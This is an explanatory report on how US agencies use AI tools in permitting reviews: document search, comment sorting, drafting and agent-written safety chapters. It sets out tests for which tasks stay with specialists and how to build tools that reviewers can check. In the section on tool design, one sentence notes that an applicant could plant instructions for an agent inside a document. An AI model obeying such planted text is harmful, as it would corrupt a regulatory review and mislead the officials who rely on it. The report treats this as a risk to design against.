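# Keeping expert judgement central when AI assists permitting and regulatory decisions

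## What permit reviewers do and where AI has entered their work

Permitting is how a public agency decides whether to allow a project or product, and on what conditions. Mines, power lines, nuclear reactors and solar farms on public land all need such decisions. Before an official signs one, specialists (agency employees or contractors trained to judge technical or legal questions) study what the project would do. In the United States, much of that study happens under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, which requires federal agencies to examine environmental effects before they act. In recent years, some of these agencies have been trying out artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to search old reviews, sort public comments and write first drafts.

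NEPA governs how an agency studies a project but leaves the decision to the agency, which may approve a harmful project once it has properly considered the harm. The study takes one of three forms, which differ in depth. A categorical exclusion is a short determination that a project belongs to a class of actions that normally have no significant effect. An environmental assessment is a longer study, used when a significant effect is unlikely or the agency does not yet know whether there will be one. An environmental impact statement, the longest form, covers projects with reasonably foreseeable significant effects. According to Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026), which draws on a public collection of about 120,000 NEPA documents, 91% of energy-related federal actions are reviewed through categorical exclusions. Larger solar projects tend to get closer study than small ones,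 and a large solar farm goes through every stage of a review.

### A solar farm, from application to signature

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), part of the US Department of the Interior, decides whether companies may build solar farms on the public land it manages. It gives permission by granting a right-of-way. The developer meets staff, then files an application with a plan of development and a fee. Realty specialists, who deal with rights over land, typically read the application first. Staff can use a checklist to confirm that every form, map and payment has arrived, but they need judgement to decide whether the company has the money and technical ability to build what it proposes, and whether to reject the application or move it up the queue. According to the BLM's *BLM Evaluates Application*, most applications outside the areas set aside for solar leasing need an environmental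 impact statement and more than 50 hours of federal work.

Once the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) has decided which issues need analysis, biologists, hydrologists, archaeologists and engineers study them. BLM's *Conduct NEPA Evaluation* lists tribes, the state historic preservation office, state wildlife agencies, the Department of Defense and holders of grazing permits among those to consult, along with the US Fish and Wildlife Service where the project could affect a species on the endangered list. BLM may let the developer prepare the studies if they meet its standards, but it makes the final determinations itself. So the agency already had a rule for information gathered and written up by others well before language models arrived.

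Suppose desert tortoises may live on the site. Collecting past surveys, range maps and species records is a search task. A biologist then has to judge whether one survey in a dry spring is enough evidence that few tortoises live there, and whether losing that habitat would be a significant effect. Two competent biologists could look at the same records and disagree about either point.

The public can comment at more than one stage. By statute, the agency must give notice that it will prepare an impact statement and ask for comments at the same time. BLM's older guidance also set a comment period of at least 90 days on the draft. That minimum may no longer apply, because the Department of the Interior moved most of its NEPA procedures from regulation into a handbook, according to its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). Once the letters arrive, somebody sorts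 them by removing duplicates, splitting long letters into separate points and grouping the points by subject. Assessing a point can take expert judgement. If a rancher writes that her well drops every August, for example, a hydrologist has to judge whether the remark exposes a gap in the groundwater study.

Drafting runs alongside all of this. An impact statement must cover:

- the foreseeable effects of the project;
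- the harmful effects that the agency cannot avoid;
- a reasonable range of alternatives, including not building;
- the relation between short-term use of the land and its long-term productivity;
- any resources that the project would commit irreversibly.

Agency staff or contractors can assemble much of the text, such as descriptions of soils, climate and applicable law, from earlier documents. But the same paragraphs also contain specialists' conclusions that look like description, such as a sentence calling the effect on groundwater "minor and temporary." NEPA makes the agency responsible for the document's scientific integrity and the reliability of its data.

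The agency then compares the alternatives and sets the conditions. For the Desert Quartzite project in California, the Bureau of Land Management (2020) chose the Resource Avoidance Alternative and authorised a 450-megawatt plant on about 2,673 acres of public land. The bureau's *Soda Mountain Solar Project Record of Decision* (2016), for another Californian project, includes as appendices a biological opinion (the formal assessment of effects on protected species), the adopted mitigation measures and a monitoring programme. A clerk can find the fencing condition that the agency attached to the last five solar farms, but it takes someone who knows tortoises to judge whether the same fence would prevent harm at the site under review, with its own washes and burrows.

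The last step is for an official to sign the decision. According to a solar project's entry on the Permitting Dashboard, a federal website that tracks large reviews, BLM decides whether to approve, approve with modification or deny the project, and on what conditions. The official who signs takes responsibility for everything the signature covers, including the parts that other people or software wrote.

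### Language models, retrieval and agents

Most of the new tools rest on language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting it from very large amounts of earlier text. If such a model is asked to describe tortoise habitat on the solar site with no documents attached, it will produce a fluent paragraph whether or not anyone has surveyed the place. The paragraph may end with a fabricated citation, meaning a reference, with plausible authors and a year, to a survey report that does not exist or does not support the claim. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) described five occasions on which errors of this kind embarrassed governments.

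A faulty reference in a permit file can violate the law. In *Western Watersheds Project et al v. Bureau of Land Management*, a federal court held that BLM had violated NEPA because an environmental assessment on grazing did not cite the studies behind its analysis of effects on sage grouse and pygmy rabbits. The court found the error harmless except that it partly frustrated one of NEPA's purposes, which is to maintain public confidence in agency decisions. It ordered BLM to publish the omitted citations. The case did not involve AI, and BLM could correct the file because the studies existed. An agency that had relied on an invented study could not correct its file as easily, because it would have no real study to cite.

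The usual remedy for fabrication is retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in a store of documents and gives them to the language model to answer from. SearchNEPA, a tool from the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), does this with past reviews. Labels on each document record the project, the type of review and the location, so a biologist can narrow the search to, say, impact statements for solar farms in one state and then ask how each one dealt with tortoises. The answer comes with sources she can open. Retrieval makes fabrication easier to catch, but the model can still misreport a passage, and the search can miss the most important survey.

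Even when a search finds the right study, reviewers must still judge whether it fits a new project. According to Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*, an Interior Department appeals board found that environmental groups were likely to show a NEPA violation in the approval of the first data centre on federal land. Officials had used a review completed for a solar plant. Search software would have found that review in seconds, but the dispute was over whether it could support the new decision.

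An agent is a language model that plans steps, uses tools such as search and file access, and revises its own work. PNNL's NEPA-MCP lets agents use federal data for early screening of a site, through more than 20 connections to sources on protected species, wetlands, floodplains, historic properties and other subjects. Given the outline of the solar farm, an agent can query these sources and combine the results into a map. The map comes with a record of which layers loaded, which came back empty and which failed. The record matters because the map shows no wetlands both when the database lists none at the site and when the wetlands layer failed to load.

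### Where agencies use AI now

SearchNEPA and NEPA-MCP are part of PermitAI, the broadest set of permitting tools in the US government. PermitAI grew out of an October 2023 executive order and a $300,000 pilot. PNNL's *Faster, More Informed Environmental Permitting with AI-Guided Support* (2024) reports that by December 2024 the laboratory had gathered 28,212 documents from 2,917 reviews, and about 30 Department of Energy evaluators were testing the search tool. PNNL's 2026 slide presentation *PermitAI* reports more than 140,000 documents and over 700 testers. PNNL's applications page gives a lower count of more than 600 users, from the departments of Energy, Agriculture and the Interior, the Army Corps of Engineers and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Most of the tools are still in beta testing and open only to federal staff.

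| Tool | What it does | What it leaves to the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| SearchNEPA | Finds past reviews and answers questions about them | Whether an old study fits the new project |
| CommentNEPA | Separates, groups and summarises public comments | Which comments expose a real problem, and how to reply |
| WriteNEPA | Produces first drafts of sections of assessments and impact statements | Whether the evidence supports each conclusion |
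| PermitCE | Suggests categorical exclusions that may apply | Whether unusual circumstances rule the exclusion out |
| PermitReg | Checks citations to statutes, regulations and executive orders | Whether the cited rule governs this case |
| PermitLex | Searches 857 federal court decisions on NEPA and extracts the courts' reasoning | What those decisions mean for the present file |
| EngageNEPA | Tracks notices and public meetings | Whom the agency should approach directly |
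| NEPA-MCP | Connects agents to environmental data | Confirming what matters against authoritative records |

PermitReg covers only legal citations. It would flag an outdated regulation in the solar farm's impact statement but not an invented tortoise survey, so a biologist would still have to look for the survey report.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, has a shorter list of AI systems. According to NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, it had two in use in January 2026: SimplifAI, which retrieves and generates text for licensing and oversight, and Microsoft's Copilot, for routine administrative work. Two other entries, for access to several commercial models, had not yet been deployed. The commission hopes SimplifAI will also preserve knowledge that would otherwise be lost when staff leave. US agencies have been changing "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence"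 in their documents since an executive order of 29 September 2026, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. NRC's *Super Intelligence* states that the two terms refer to the same systems.

*Burgum launches AI initiative at Interior Department* (Richards, 2025) reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, whose department includes BLM, issued an AI order in September 2025 that creates a chief AI officer. The order covers permitting and requires a human in the loop, meaning a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (McMaster, 2025) promises "meaningful human oversight" across the department, which is a harder standard to meet than simply having a reviewer.

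States have begun their own experiments with AI. Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, a note from a US law firm, mentions a Minnesota project to streamline environmental permitting and a Californian one for rebuilding permits after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Many of the questions about a replacement house concern whether the plans meet a written building code. Software can check this more readily than it can assess the loss of habitat from a desert solar farm.

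### Finding, drafting and deciding

These uses fall into three roles. AI *finds and sorts* when it locates past reviews or groups comments. It *drafts or recommends* when it writes a section of an impact statement or proposes a categorical exclusion. It *decides* when its output takes effect without a person's approval. PermitCE, for example, is finding when it lists exclusions used for similar projects and recommending when it proposes one for the project at hand. It would be deciding if the agency's system recorded that proposal as the official determination without anyone reading it. An agency's legal duties depend in part on which role the AI plays.

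Officially, none of the federal tools above makes decisions. PNNL's *PermitAI*, the project's main page, describes its tools as supporting expert review and decision-making without replacing either, and the NRC rules out AI as a substitute for professional judgement or legal interpretation. These statements describe how staff should use the tools, but in practice a tool can end up making part of a decision. If comment software files the rancher's remark about her well under "general opposition", the hydrologist may never see it, and the software will in effect have decided a technical question. Similarly, a tired reviewer who leaves "minor and temporary" in a machine-written draft has adopted a finding that no specialist made.

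### The case for using AI, and for caution

The most common argument for the tools is that they could reduce delay. In 2024 Sameera Horawalavithana, who leads PermitAI, said an environmental impact statement usually takes two to four years and costs $100,000 to $1 million. Another argument is the volume of work, since federal agencies evaluate thousands of NEPA documents a year. Reviewers told Horawalavithana that poor access to earlier reviews made each new one "like starting from scratch each time", a problem that a search tool directly addresses. The tools could also make reviews more consistent. Agencies differ in mission, expertise and guidance, so similar projects can get dissimilar documents, and a reviewer who can see how others handled the same question is more likely to treat similar projects the same way.

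The argument about delay needs qualifying because few actions require a multi-year impact statement. Since 91% of energy-related actions already take the shortest route, drafting impact statements faster would help a small number of large, often important projects. Tools that suggest categorical exclusions affect far more decisions, each with less at stake and probably less scrutiny.

Besides fabricated citations, Beveridge & Diamond lists bias and the difficulty of explaining an AI output as reasons for caution. It also warns that a project's opponents may use an agency's reliance on AI against it in court, even if the documents contain no mistakes. The firm considers it unsettled how far judges will defer to decisions that rest on AI. Former federal officials have similarly warned that courts may overturn actions that agencies took with AI's help, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking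 Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). They were discussing general rules, not individual permits, but a developer has reason to take the warning seriously. If a court sends the solar farm's approval back because nobody can show how a biologist reached the finding on tortoises, the agency may have to redo the work, and litigation could take up the months that the software saved in drafting.

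## Choosing which tasks AI may do and which stay with specialists

An agency can avoid some of these disputes by deciding which tasks to give to AI before it buys a tool. Otherwise the seller may decide through the tool's design. At a 2025 PNNL workshop, James McWalter, chief executive of the software company Paces, demonstrated a tool that drafts a report for a large power project in under twenty minutes, a job that otherwise takes two to twelve weeks. His goal was full automation. Someone in the audience worried that permits would "just become checkboxes". The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Where AI Fits, and Where It Doesn't* recounts the exchange and argues that AI suits structured tasks in which someone can correct a mistake before the decision becomes final, but should not have the last word on work that involves weighing public interests or interpreting contested law.

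### Four questions about each task

People can correct only the mistakes they notice, and a reviewer who reads an AI summary cannot see what the summary omits. An agency therefore needs to ask about omissions separately. Four questions cover most of the ground:

1. Can a specialist check the output against a source? A biologist can open the survey that a search tool cites and compare the two. She cannot do the same with a statement that a loss of habitat is "minor", because no document contains the answer.
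2. Can someone correct an error before the decision is final? Staff can move a wrongly grouped comment at any time before the agency replies. Once bulldozers have crossed the tortoise burrows, a correction comes too late.
3. Does the task weigh competing values or unclear law? Examples are how much habitat to give up for a given amount of solar power, and whether a "reasonable range" of alternatives must include a smaller plant.
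4. How serious is a miss? A miss is something the tool should have found or mentioned and did not.

A specialist or the responsible official does any task that depends on values or unclear law, and AI may only gather material for it. The same applies to a task whose output nobody can check, unless the agency can redesign it so that each statement cites a source passage. If nobody could correct an error in time, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. The amount of checking then depends on how serious a miss would be. Checking a sample may be enough for duplicate form letters, but for tortoise surveys a biologist should run a second search in a different way.

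The questions work only on small tasks. "Write the groundwater section" is too big to sort because it combines well records, a description of the aquifer and a conclusion about the rancher's water supply. In a 2026 conference talk described by the Environmental Policy Innovation Center, environmental consultant Lauren Schramm counted drafting full NEPA sections among the frivolous uses of AI. One of her examples was a generated paragraph that said four times that wetlands are important and promised mitigation without naming an amount or a measure. PNNL's WriteNEPA, however, does draft sections. Splitting the task removes part of the disagreement, since a specialist can check a description of soils line by line. Conclusions can be mistaken for description in a finished draft, so a simple precaution is to have the tool leave them blank.

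Applied to the solar farm, the questions give these results:

| Task | Can a specialist check it against a source? | Can someone correct it in time? | Values or unclear law? | How serious is a miss? | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find past tortoise studies | Yes, for the studies found | Yes, while the study is in draft | No | High | AI searches; a biologist searches again another way |
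| Check that the application is complete | Yes, against the checklist | Yes | No | Low; staff can ask for the form later | AI checks; a realty specialist confirms any rejection |
| Screen maps for wetlands and protected species | Yes, against official records | Yes, if field surveys follow | No | High | AI screens; specialists confirm on the ground |
| Describe soils and climate | Yes | Yes | No | Usually low | AI drafts; a specialist checks each statement |
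| Remove duplicate comments and group the rest | Yes, against the letters | Yes, until the agency replies | Sometimes | High for a lone technical point | AI groups; staff read every letter that is not a form letter |
| Reply to technical comments | In part | Yes, until publication | Often | High | A specialist decides the answer; AI may help with wording |
| Judge whether one dry-spring survey is enough | No | Only until the official signs | Yes, on how much uncertainty to accept | High | A biologist |
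| Find whether the habitat loss is significant | No | Only until the official signs | Yes | High | A biologist advises; the official decides |

Missing a past study could be among the worst errors, even though searching for studies looks like the safest task in the table. If the tool returns nine surveys that found no tortoises and misses the tenth, which found twenty, the biologist can verify all nine and still reach the wrong conclusion. AI can help even with the finding of significance, by listing how earlier reviews rated similar losses. The list is useful background, but the official still has to decide how much loss to accept at this site.

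Better models will change some of these entries. An agency whose search tool rarely misses a survey could reasonably spend less time on second searches. But however accurate the models become, a choice between protecting tortoises and generating electricity has no checkable answer, and the public can hold an official responsible for that choice in a way it cannot hold software responsible.

### The US test for high-impact AI

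The four questions are a working method and have no legal force. The main federal rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It attaches extra duties to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers effects on civil rights and privacy, access to government programmes and critical resources, human health and safety, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets.

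Harm to the environment is not on that list. M-24-10, the 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced, included serious environmental damage in its definition of safety-impacting AI. The current definition might not cover a tool that largely determined the tortoise finding, but it could cover one that determined whether the rancher's well stayed safe to drink from, because the list refers to health. The developer might also argue that public land is a critical government resource, but M-25-21 does not define that term.

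OMB states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. However, a tool used in a sensitive process may not count as high-impact if its output is not a principal basis for the result.

A decision can have several principal bases, such as a field survey, a groundwater model and an AI risk score, but only one primary basis. *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McInerny and Brandon, 2026), a memorandum to Interior Department purchasing staff, uses "the primary basis" as the test. A contracting officer who followed that wording could leave out an AI tool that counted for as much as the field survey. The memorandum presents its version as OMB's own definition, so OMB's broader original is safer to apply.

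OMB also lists fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision. Environmental permitting is not one of them, but a review could involve some of the listed uses, including the design of infrastructure that would endanger people if it failed and translation for an interaction that directly informs an agency decision. Software that translates a Spanish-speaking farmworker's testimony at a public meeting could therefore qualify, even though the tool that drafts the impact statement does not. An official can rebut the presumption in writing. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 110 federal systems that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not.

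Once an agency classes a use as high-impact, it must:

- test the system before use, against the results expected in practice;
- write an impact assessment, have someone outside the development team review it, and have an official sign to accept the risk;
- monitor the system for harm and for changes in performance;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
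- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that the requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver each year. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer certifies them, and the agency applies the practices where it can. People affected by a pilot should also be able to opt out when possible.

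M-25-21 still applied in spring 2026. In April, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still listed it among the relevant policies on the page for its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*. OMB's December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, separately covers neutrality requirements for the language models that agencies buy.

### The Interior Department's human in the loop

For the solar farm, the Interior Department's own rules go further than the high-impact label. Secretary Burgum's September 2025 order requires a human in the loop and directs staff to keep "oversight and accountability" with the department, as Beveridge & Diamond note. Burgum said the department already used AI in environmental reviews, according to Fox News' *AI-controlled lawnmowers tested on National Mall under Trump plan*.

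The department's chief AI officer turned the principle into a working rule five months later. *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (McMaster, 2026) requires human review of every generated output that staff put into an official document. This covers the tortoise chapter whether or not anyone calls the tool high-impact. However, the policy requires the same "human oversight and review" for a paragraph on rainfall as for a finding of significance, and it lists drafting "documents of all kinds" among routine, low-risk uses.

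The policy also does not define a sufficient review. Interior could borrow the definition in the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), which requires a responsible person to confirm that the output is factually correct and appropriate for its use, and to be willing to stand behind it. By that measure, a BLM editor could approve the rainfall paragraph after checking the weather records but could not approve the finding on tortoises. Bridget Dooling, a law professor quoted in the National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), goes further and calls the human in the loop "an impoverished way to think about what agencies owe the public".

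Interior's incentives may also affect how staff sort tasks. McMaster suggests exploring rewards for "responsible risk acceptance" that speeds up progress, and McInerny and Brandon mention recognition and bonuses. Such rewards could correct a habit of refusing every new tool, but they also give managers a reason to classify a doubtful task as low-risk. Someone without a stake in the schedule should therefore review the sorting.

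### Canada and Europe draw the line elsewhere

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that assist human judgement as well as those that replace it, so a tool that only recommends an answer can fall under it even though an official signs the decision. The department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four levels based on how severe and lasting its effects could be on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on the sustainability of ecosystems. Systems at the two lower levels may make decisions without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the two upper levels.

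A Canadian department that used AI to recommend approval of a desert solar farm would probably fall under one of the directive's higher levels, since cleared habitat can take decades to recover. The directive therefore considers whether errors can be corrected, which the American test does not. It is less helpful on omissions, because a department can have a person sign the decision and still give that person an incomplete file.

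The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. The list includes safety components of electricity supply and systems that assess who may receive essential public benefits, but not environmental permitting as such. A listed use can be exempt from the high-risk label if the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment, unless it profiles people. Under this approach, sorting files would usually count as assistance.

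Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The design must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so an agency in Europe should confirm which date applies.

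European data protection law comes closest to addressing recommendations that nobody really questions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that applicants could otherwise be left without an explanation of the score, because the lender could not give one and the agency would not have to.

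Article 22 protects individuals, so a homeowner seeking a permit might be able to use it to challenge the handling of an application, but a solar company could not. The court's reasoning is useful more widely because it depends on what the recipient does with the output. If an office scores applications by computer and its realty specialists reject nearly every one that scores below 40, the office would have trouble maintaining that the specialists make the decisions, even if they sign each rejection.

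### The line tested on EPA's inventory

Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, which show how they apply the "principal basis" test. The 2025 inventories list 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, more than twice the 2024 total, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). AI Analytics counts 445 of them, or about 12%, as high-impact. EPA's inventory lists 82 numbered items. The National Law Review found that EPA classed two as high-impact, one in use and one not yet deployed. A third use, a pilot that searches surveillance video for investigators, was presumed high-impact, but EPA did not confirm the label.

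EPA labels two of its AI systems high-impact, and both concern enforcement. One, already in use, helps choose which large producers of hazardous waste to inspect. The other, still in preparation, reviews documents, photographs and videos for breaches of lead paint rules. EPA did not give this label to a deployed system that ranks scientific papers for reviews of national air quality standards, although a paper ranked near the bottom may go unread. The count is low partly because many of EPA's uses are ordinary office work, such as scheduling and comparing documents. FedScoop also reported that agencies differ widely in what they disclose as high-impact.

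The hardest item to classify is Item 57, a pilot in which EPA's Region 8 office uses generative AI to summarise public comments and draft responses. EPA does not call it high-impact, on the grounds that the output is not the "principal basis" for a decision. The agency's public guidance on comments supports that reading, because EPA explains there that the comments remain the basis for its responses and that people supervise the whole process. But on the same page, last updated in October 2025, EPA also says that humans draft the responses, which is hard to reconcile with a pilot in which AI drafts them.

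The objection to EPA's reason is that a summary can determine which evidence the decision-maker sees. If it leaves out the rancher's evidence that her well is falling, that evidence is lost without anyone having rejected it, and the reasons given for the decision don't mention the summary. OMB recognises this problem in its account of AI risk, which includes cases where AI "merely informs" a decision and cases where it works in the background without anyone noticing that a choice has been made.

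Some sorting tools discard even more. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use one to label each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule, according to SEJ. Such a label would record the rancher's position but not her evidence. Another EPA project, not yet deployed, would pick out the "substantive material" in comments on proposed rules. This is closer to making a decision than summarising is, because whether a point is substantive affects whether the agency must answer it.

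EPA could fairly reply that its officials relied on other people's sorting long before language models arrived. Cadmus' *AI for Processing Public Comments* (2026) describes a workflow in which a contractor's reviewer reads the comments and codes them into excerpts, a second reviewer verifies the coding, and the two discuss any disagreement. EPA then receives the excerpts sorted by topic. If a software summary counts as a principal basis for the decision, a contractor's selection arguably did too.

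The comparison helps EPA only if the new process keeps the second reader. One model with one set of instructions can miss the same unusual point in thousands of letters, which two people are unlikely to do. EPA's classification is defensible on the wording of M-25-21, but it is a poor guide to how carefully staff should handle the task. Even a high-impact label might have changed little during the pilot, given the exemption.

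The four questions give a more useful answer than the label. Region 8 can let software group the comments and write summaries that link to the original letters, since staff can check both. Specialists should still decide which points are substantive and how the agency answers them. In the solar-farm review, the hydrologist would receive the rancher's whole letter and its summary, then decide whether the groundwater study needs another look.

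## Building the tool so that a specialist can check its work

A hydrologist can compare the rancher's letter with its summary in a few minutes if the software keeps the two together. That depends on how developers build the tool, especially how much of the process they leave to the language model.

In one design, ordinary software runs the process and calls a language model for small, fixed tasks, such as listing the concerns in a letter. Every letter goes through the same steps, which a programmer can read in the code. The alternative is an agent, which receives a goal, such as writing a section on groundwater, and plans its own steps. An agent can search again when its first search finds little, which helps when nobody has listed the sources in advance. But it may take different steps each time, so a specialist who finds an error has to do more to reconstruct how it happened. An agent with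 wide access to files can also do more damage if an applicant has planted instructions for it in a document.

In *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines*, Raab, Nally and colleagues (2025) strongly prefer fixed tasks for work with serious consequences. They built CommentNEPA, PNNL's comment tool, on that principle.

### How CommentNEPA handles a letter

Suppose the rancher sends two pages that welcome solar power, complain about lorries and mention in passing that her well drops every August. CommentNEPA processes the letter in four stages:

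1. A language model summarises the letter's main concerns, leaving out who wrote it and in what tone.
2. Using both the summary and the original letter, the model lists each concern with quotations that support it.
3. The model assigns each concern to one or more categories, such as "terrestrial ecology", following guidance from the specialists.
4. The model summarises each category, with citations to the letters.

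The summary could omit the well. The model receives the whole letter again at the next stage and can still pick up the point, but it is less likely to if the summary mentions only lorries. Leaving out who wrote the letter is also a problem, because a hydrologist would want to know that the remark comes from someone who has watched the well for years.

With typed output, programmers specify in advance what form each answer must take. When the model sorts concerns, for example, the software gives it a list of permitted categories and accepts nothing else. The model therefore cannot invent a category that no specialist is responsible for. It can still put a concern in the wrong category, because typing controls only the form of an answer.

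The software then checks that each quotation occurs in the letter. It uses fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences, such as the run-together words that scanning can produce. But if the setting is too loose, a quotation that has lost the word "not" might pass. A simple safeguard is to display the sentence from the original letter instead of the model's copy.

This check does not cover the concern itself, which the model writes in its own words. The rancher's sentence "my well drops every August" could appear, correctly quoted, under the concern "opposes the project's use of water", even though she never said that. The check also cannot find sentences that the model never quoted. Without specialists' corrections, CommentNEPA quoted fewer than a quarter of the sentences that specialists had selected from the same letters.

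To help people trace mistakes, CommentNEPA stores every input, prompt, output and piece of feedback in a database, along with the links between them. A hydrologist who doubts a line in the groundwater summary can follow it back through the concern and the quotation to the letter, and see which prompt produced each step. The database also holds the explanations the model generated for its answers, which are worth reading but may not describe how it reached those answers.

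### How specialists' corrections change the prompts

CommentNEPA's developers do not retrain the language model. Instead, a model writes alternative prompts for each task, and the software uses the better ones more often. It judges a prompt by its average loss, a score that rises as the outputs get worse. The probability of choosing prompt *i* is:

e^(−βLᵢ) ÷ the sum of e^(−βLⱼ) over all the options

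Here L is a prompt's average loss, and β sets how strongly the software favours prompts that have done well. One of the options is always to try a new prompt, which the software treats as if its loss were the average of those already tried. With three existing prompts, the choice might look like this:

| Option | Average loss | Chance of use when β = 1 | Chance of use when β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
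| Prompt A | 0.2 | 33% | 67% |
| Prompt B | 0.5 | 24% | 15% |
| Prompt C | 0.8 | 18% | 3% |
| A new prompt | 0.5 (assumed) | 24% | 15% |

Specialists don't have time to rate thousands of outputs, so a separate model task, the critic, rates them too. When a specialist and the critic both rate the same output, the software penalises the critic's prompt by the square of the difference between their ratings. If the hydrologist gives a loss of 0.8 to a summary that omitted the well and the critic gives it 0.2, the penalty is 0.36. Over time the software should favour critic prompts that agree with specialists, so a few human ratings can influence many automatic ones.

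Specialists review the work in batches of, say, 100 letters, and their ratings affect the next batch. An agency that corrects the tool halfway through should rerun the earlier letters, or the people who wrote promptly will get the worst processing. The choice of raters also matters, because specialists differ over how much text to select, and some call each other "lumpers" and "splitters". If only wildlife biologists rate the outputs, the critic may learn little about what a hydrologist needs.

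There is little evidence for this part of the design. Raab and colleagues showed that average loss fell over 100 trials on a toy task, counting words that contain rare letters. Their four tests on real public comments used no specialist feedback, so it is still unknown whether occasional corrections improve the sorting of such comments.

### Agents and long drafts

Comments arrive one letter at a time, so they suit a fixed sequence of steps. A chapter of a safety analysis draws on many documents at once, so developers have tried using agents to draft it. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a Microsoft permitting tool to draft one chapter for a reactor test facility at Idaho National Laboratory. One agent coordinated the work while others did the research, writing and review.

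Safety analysts found the result usable as a first draft and estimated that it would save about half the usual writing time. They did not time themselves to confirm this. The draft also contained errors that matter in a safety document:

- In a section that the team examined closely, the tool gave the containment building's leak limit as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second. The design document put it at 5,500, and no source contained the higher figure.
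- The chapter described emergency cooling and boric acid systems that belong to other types of reactor.
- It gave a thermal power of 600 megawatts, although the facility can host reactors of only up to 20.
- Parts of the agents' conversation with each other appeared in the text, because the software had cut them off before they finished.

Much of the error came from the language model, GPT-4o from May 2024. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both gave the correct leak limit when given the same prompt for that section, and models have improved since. But GPT-5.2 left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. A safety analyst would notice that omission at once, but an editor checking each sentence against its source would miss it.

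A month later the Department of Energy (2026) announced a faster demonstration. Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, converted the type of safety analysis the department uses into text for a licence application to the NRC. It wrote 208 pages in about a day, which would normally take a team four to six weeks. The text made up chapter 5 of an application for a generic reactor design, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). The comparison covers only the writing. Specialists had already produced the safety analyses Gordian used, and someone still had to review the 208 pages.

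Gordian retrieves passages and cites them in its output. Experts wrote "skill modules", sets of instructions that control each step. The instructions include which regulations apply, what each section must contain and how the tool checks its own work. Public accounts describe these instructions in more detail than any planning by the tool, so Gordian is probably somewhere between a tool that follows fixed steps and an agent that plans its own.

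A specialist who reviewed the chapter called it consistent with a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first version. The department has not said how many errors it contained, but a spokesperson told Nuclear News that the tool had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. For example, operators might normally keep a coolant between 500 and 550 degrees, with a safety limit of 600. Because all three numbers may appear in the same paragraph of the source, a draft that gives 600 as the top of the normal range would cite the right page but remove the 50-degree safety margin.

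These demonstrations do not show which design writes better drafts, because nobody ran both on the same chapter with the same model. They also concern documents that an applicant would submit for a regulator to review. An agency can combine the designs by letting an agent plan its searches while ordinary software checks the quotations, keeps the log and controls what leaves the system. This keeps most of the agent's flexibility, and the specialist no longer has to rely on the agent to check its own work.

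### Why a citation is not enough

Putting a source beside every claim is still the most useful rule, because the reviewer can compare the claim with its source instead of searching for it. An agency should attach the source to the individual sentence, with a page or section number, since a list of references at the end leaves the reviewer to guess which document supports which claim. But several kinds of error can remain even with these citations, as a case from Alaska shows.

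Deena Bishop, Alaska's education commissioner, used generative AI to find sources for a draft resolution on mobile phones in schools. Juneau Empire's *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI* reports that four of the six citations in the published document were false. The false citations named real journals and had working links, but the links led to other articles. One supposed study of phone bans linked to a paper about sexualised behaviour on Facebook. Software that tested only whether the links opened would not have caught these errors.

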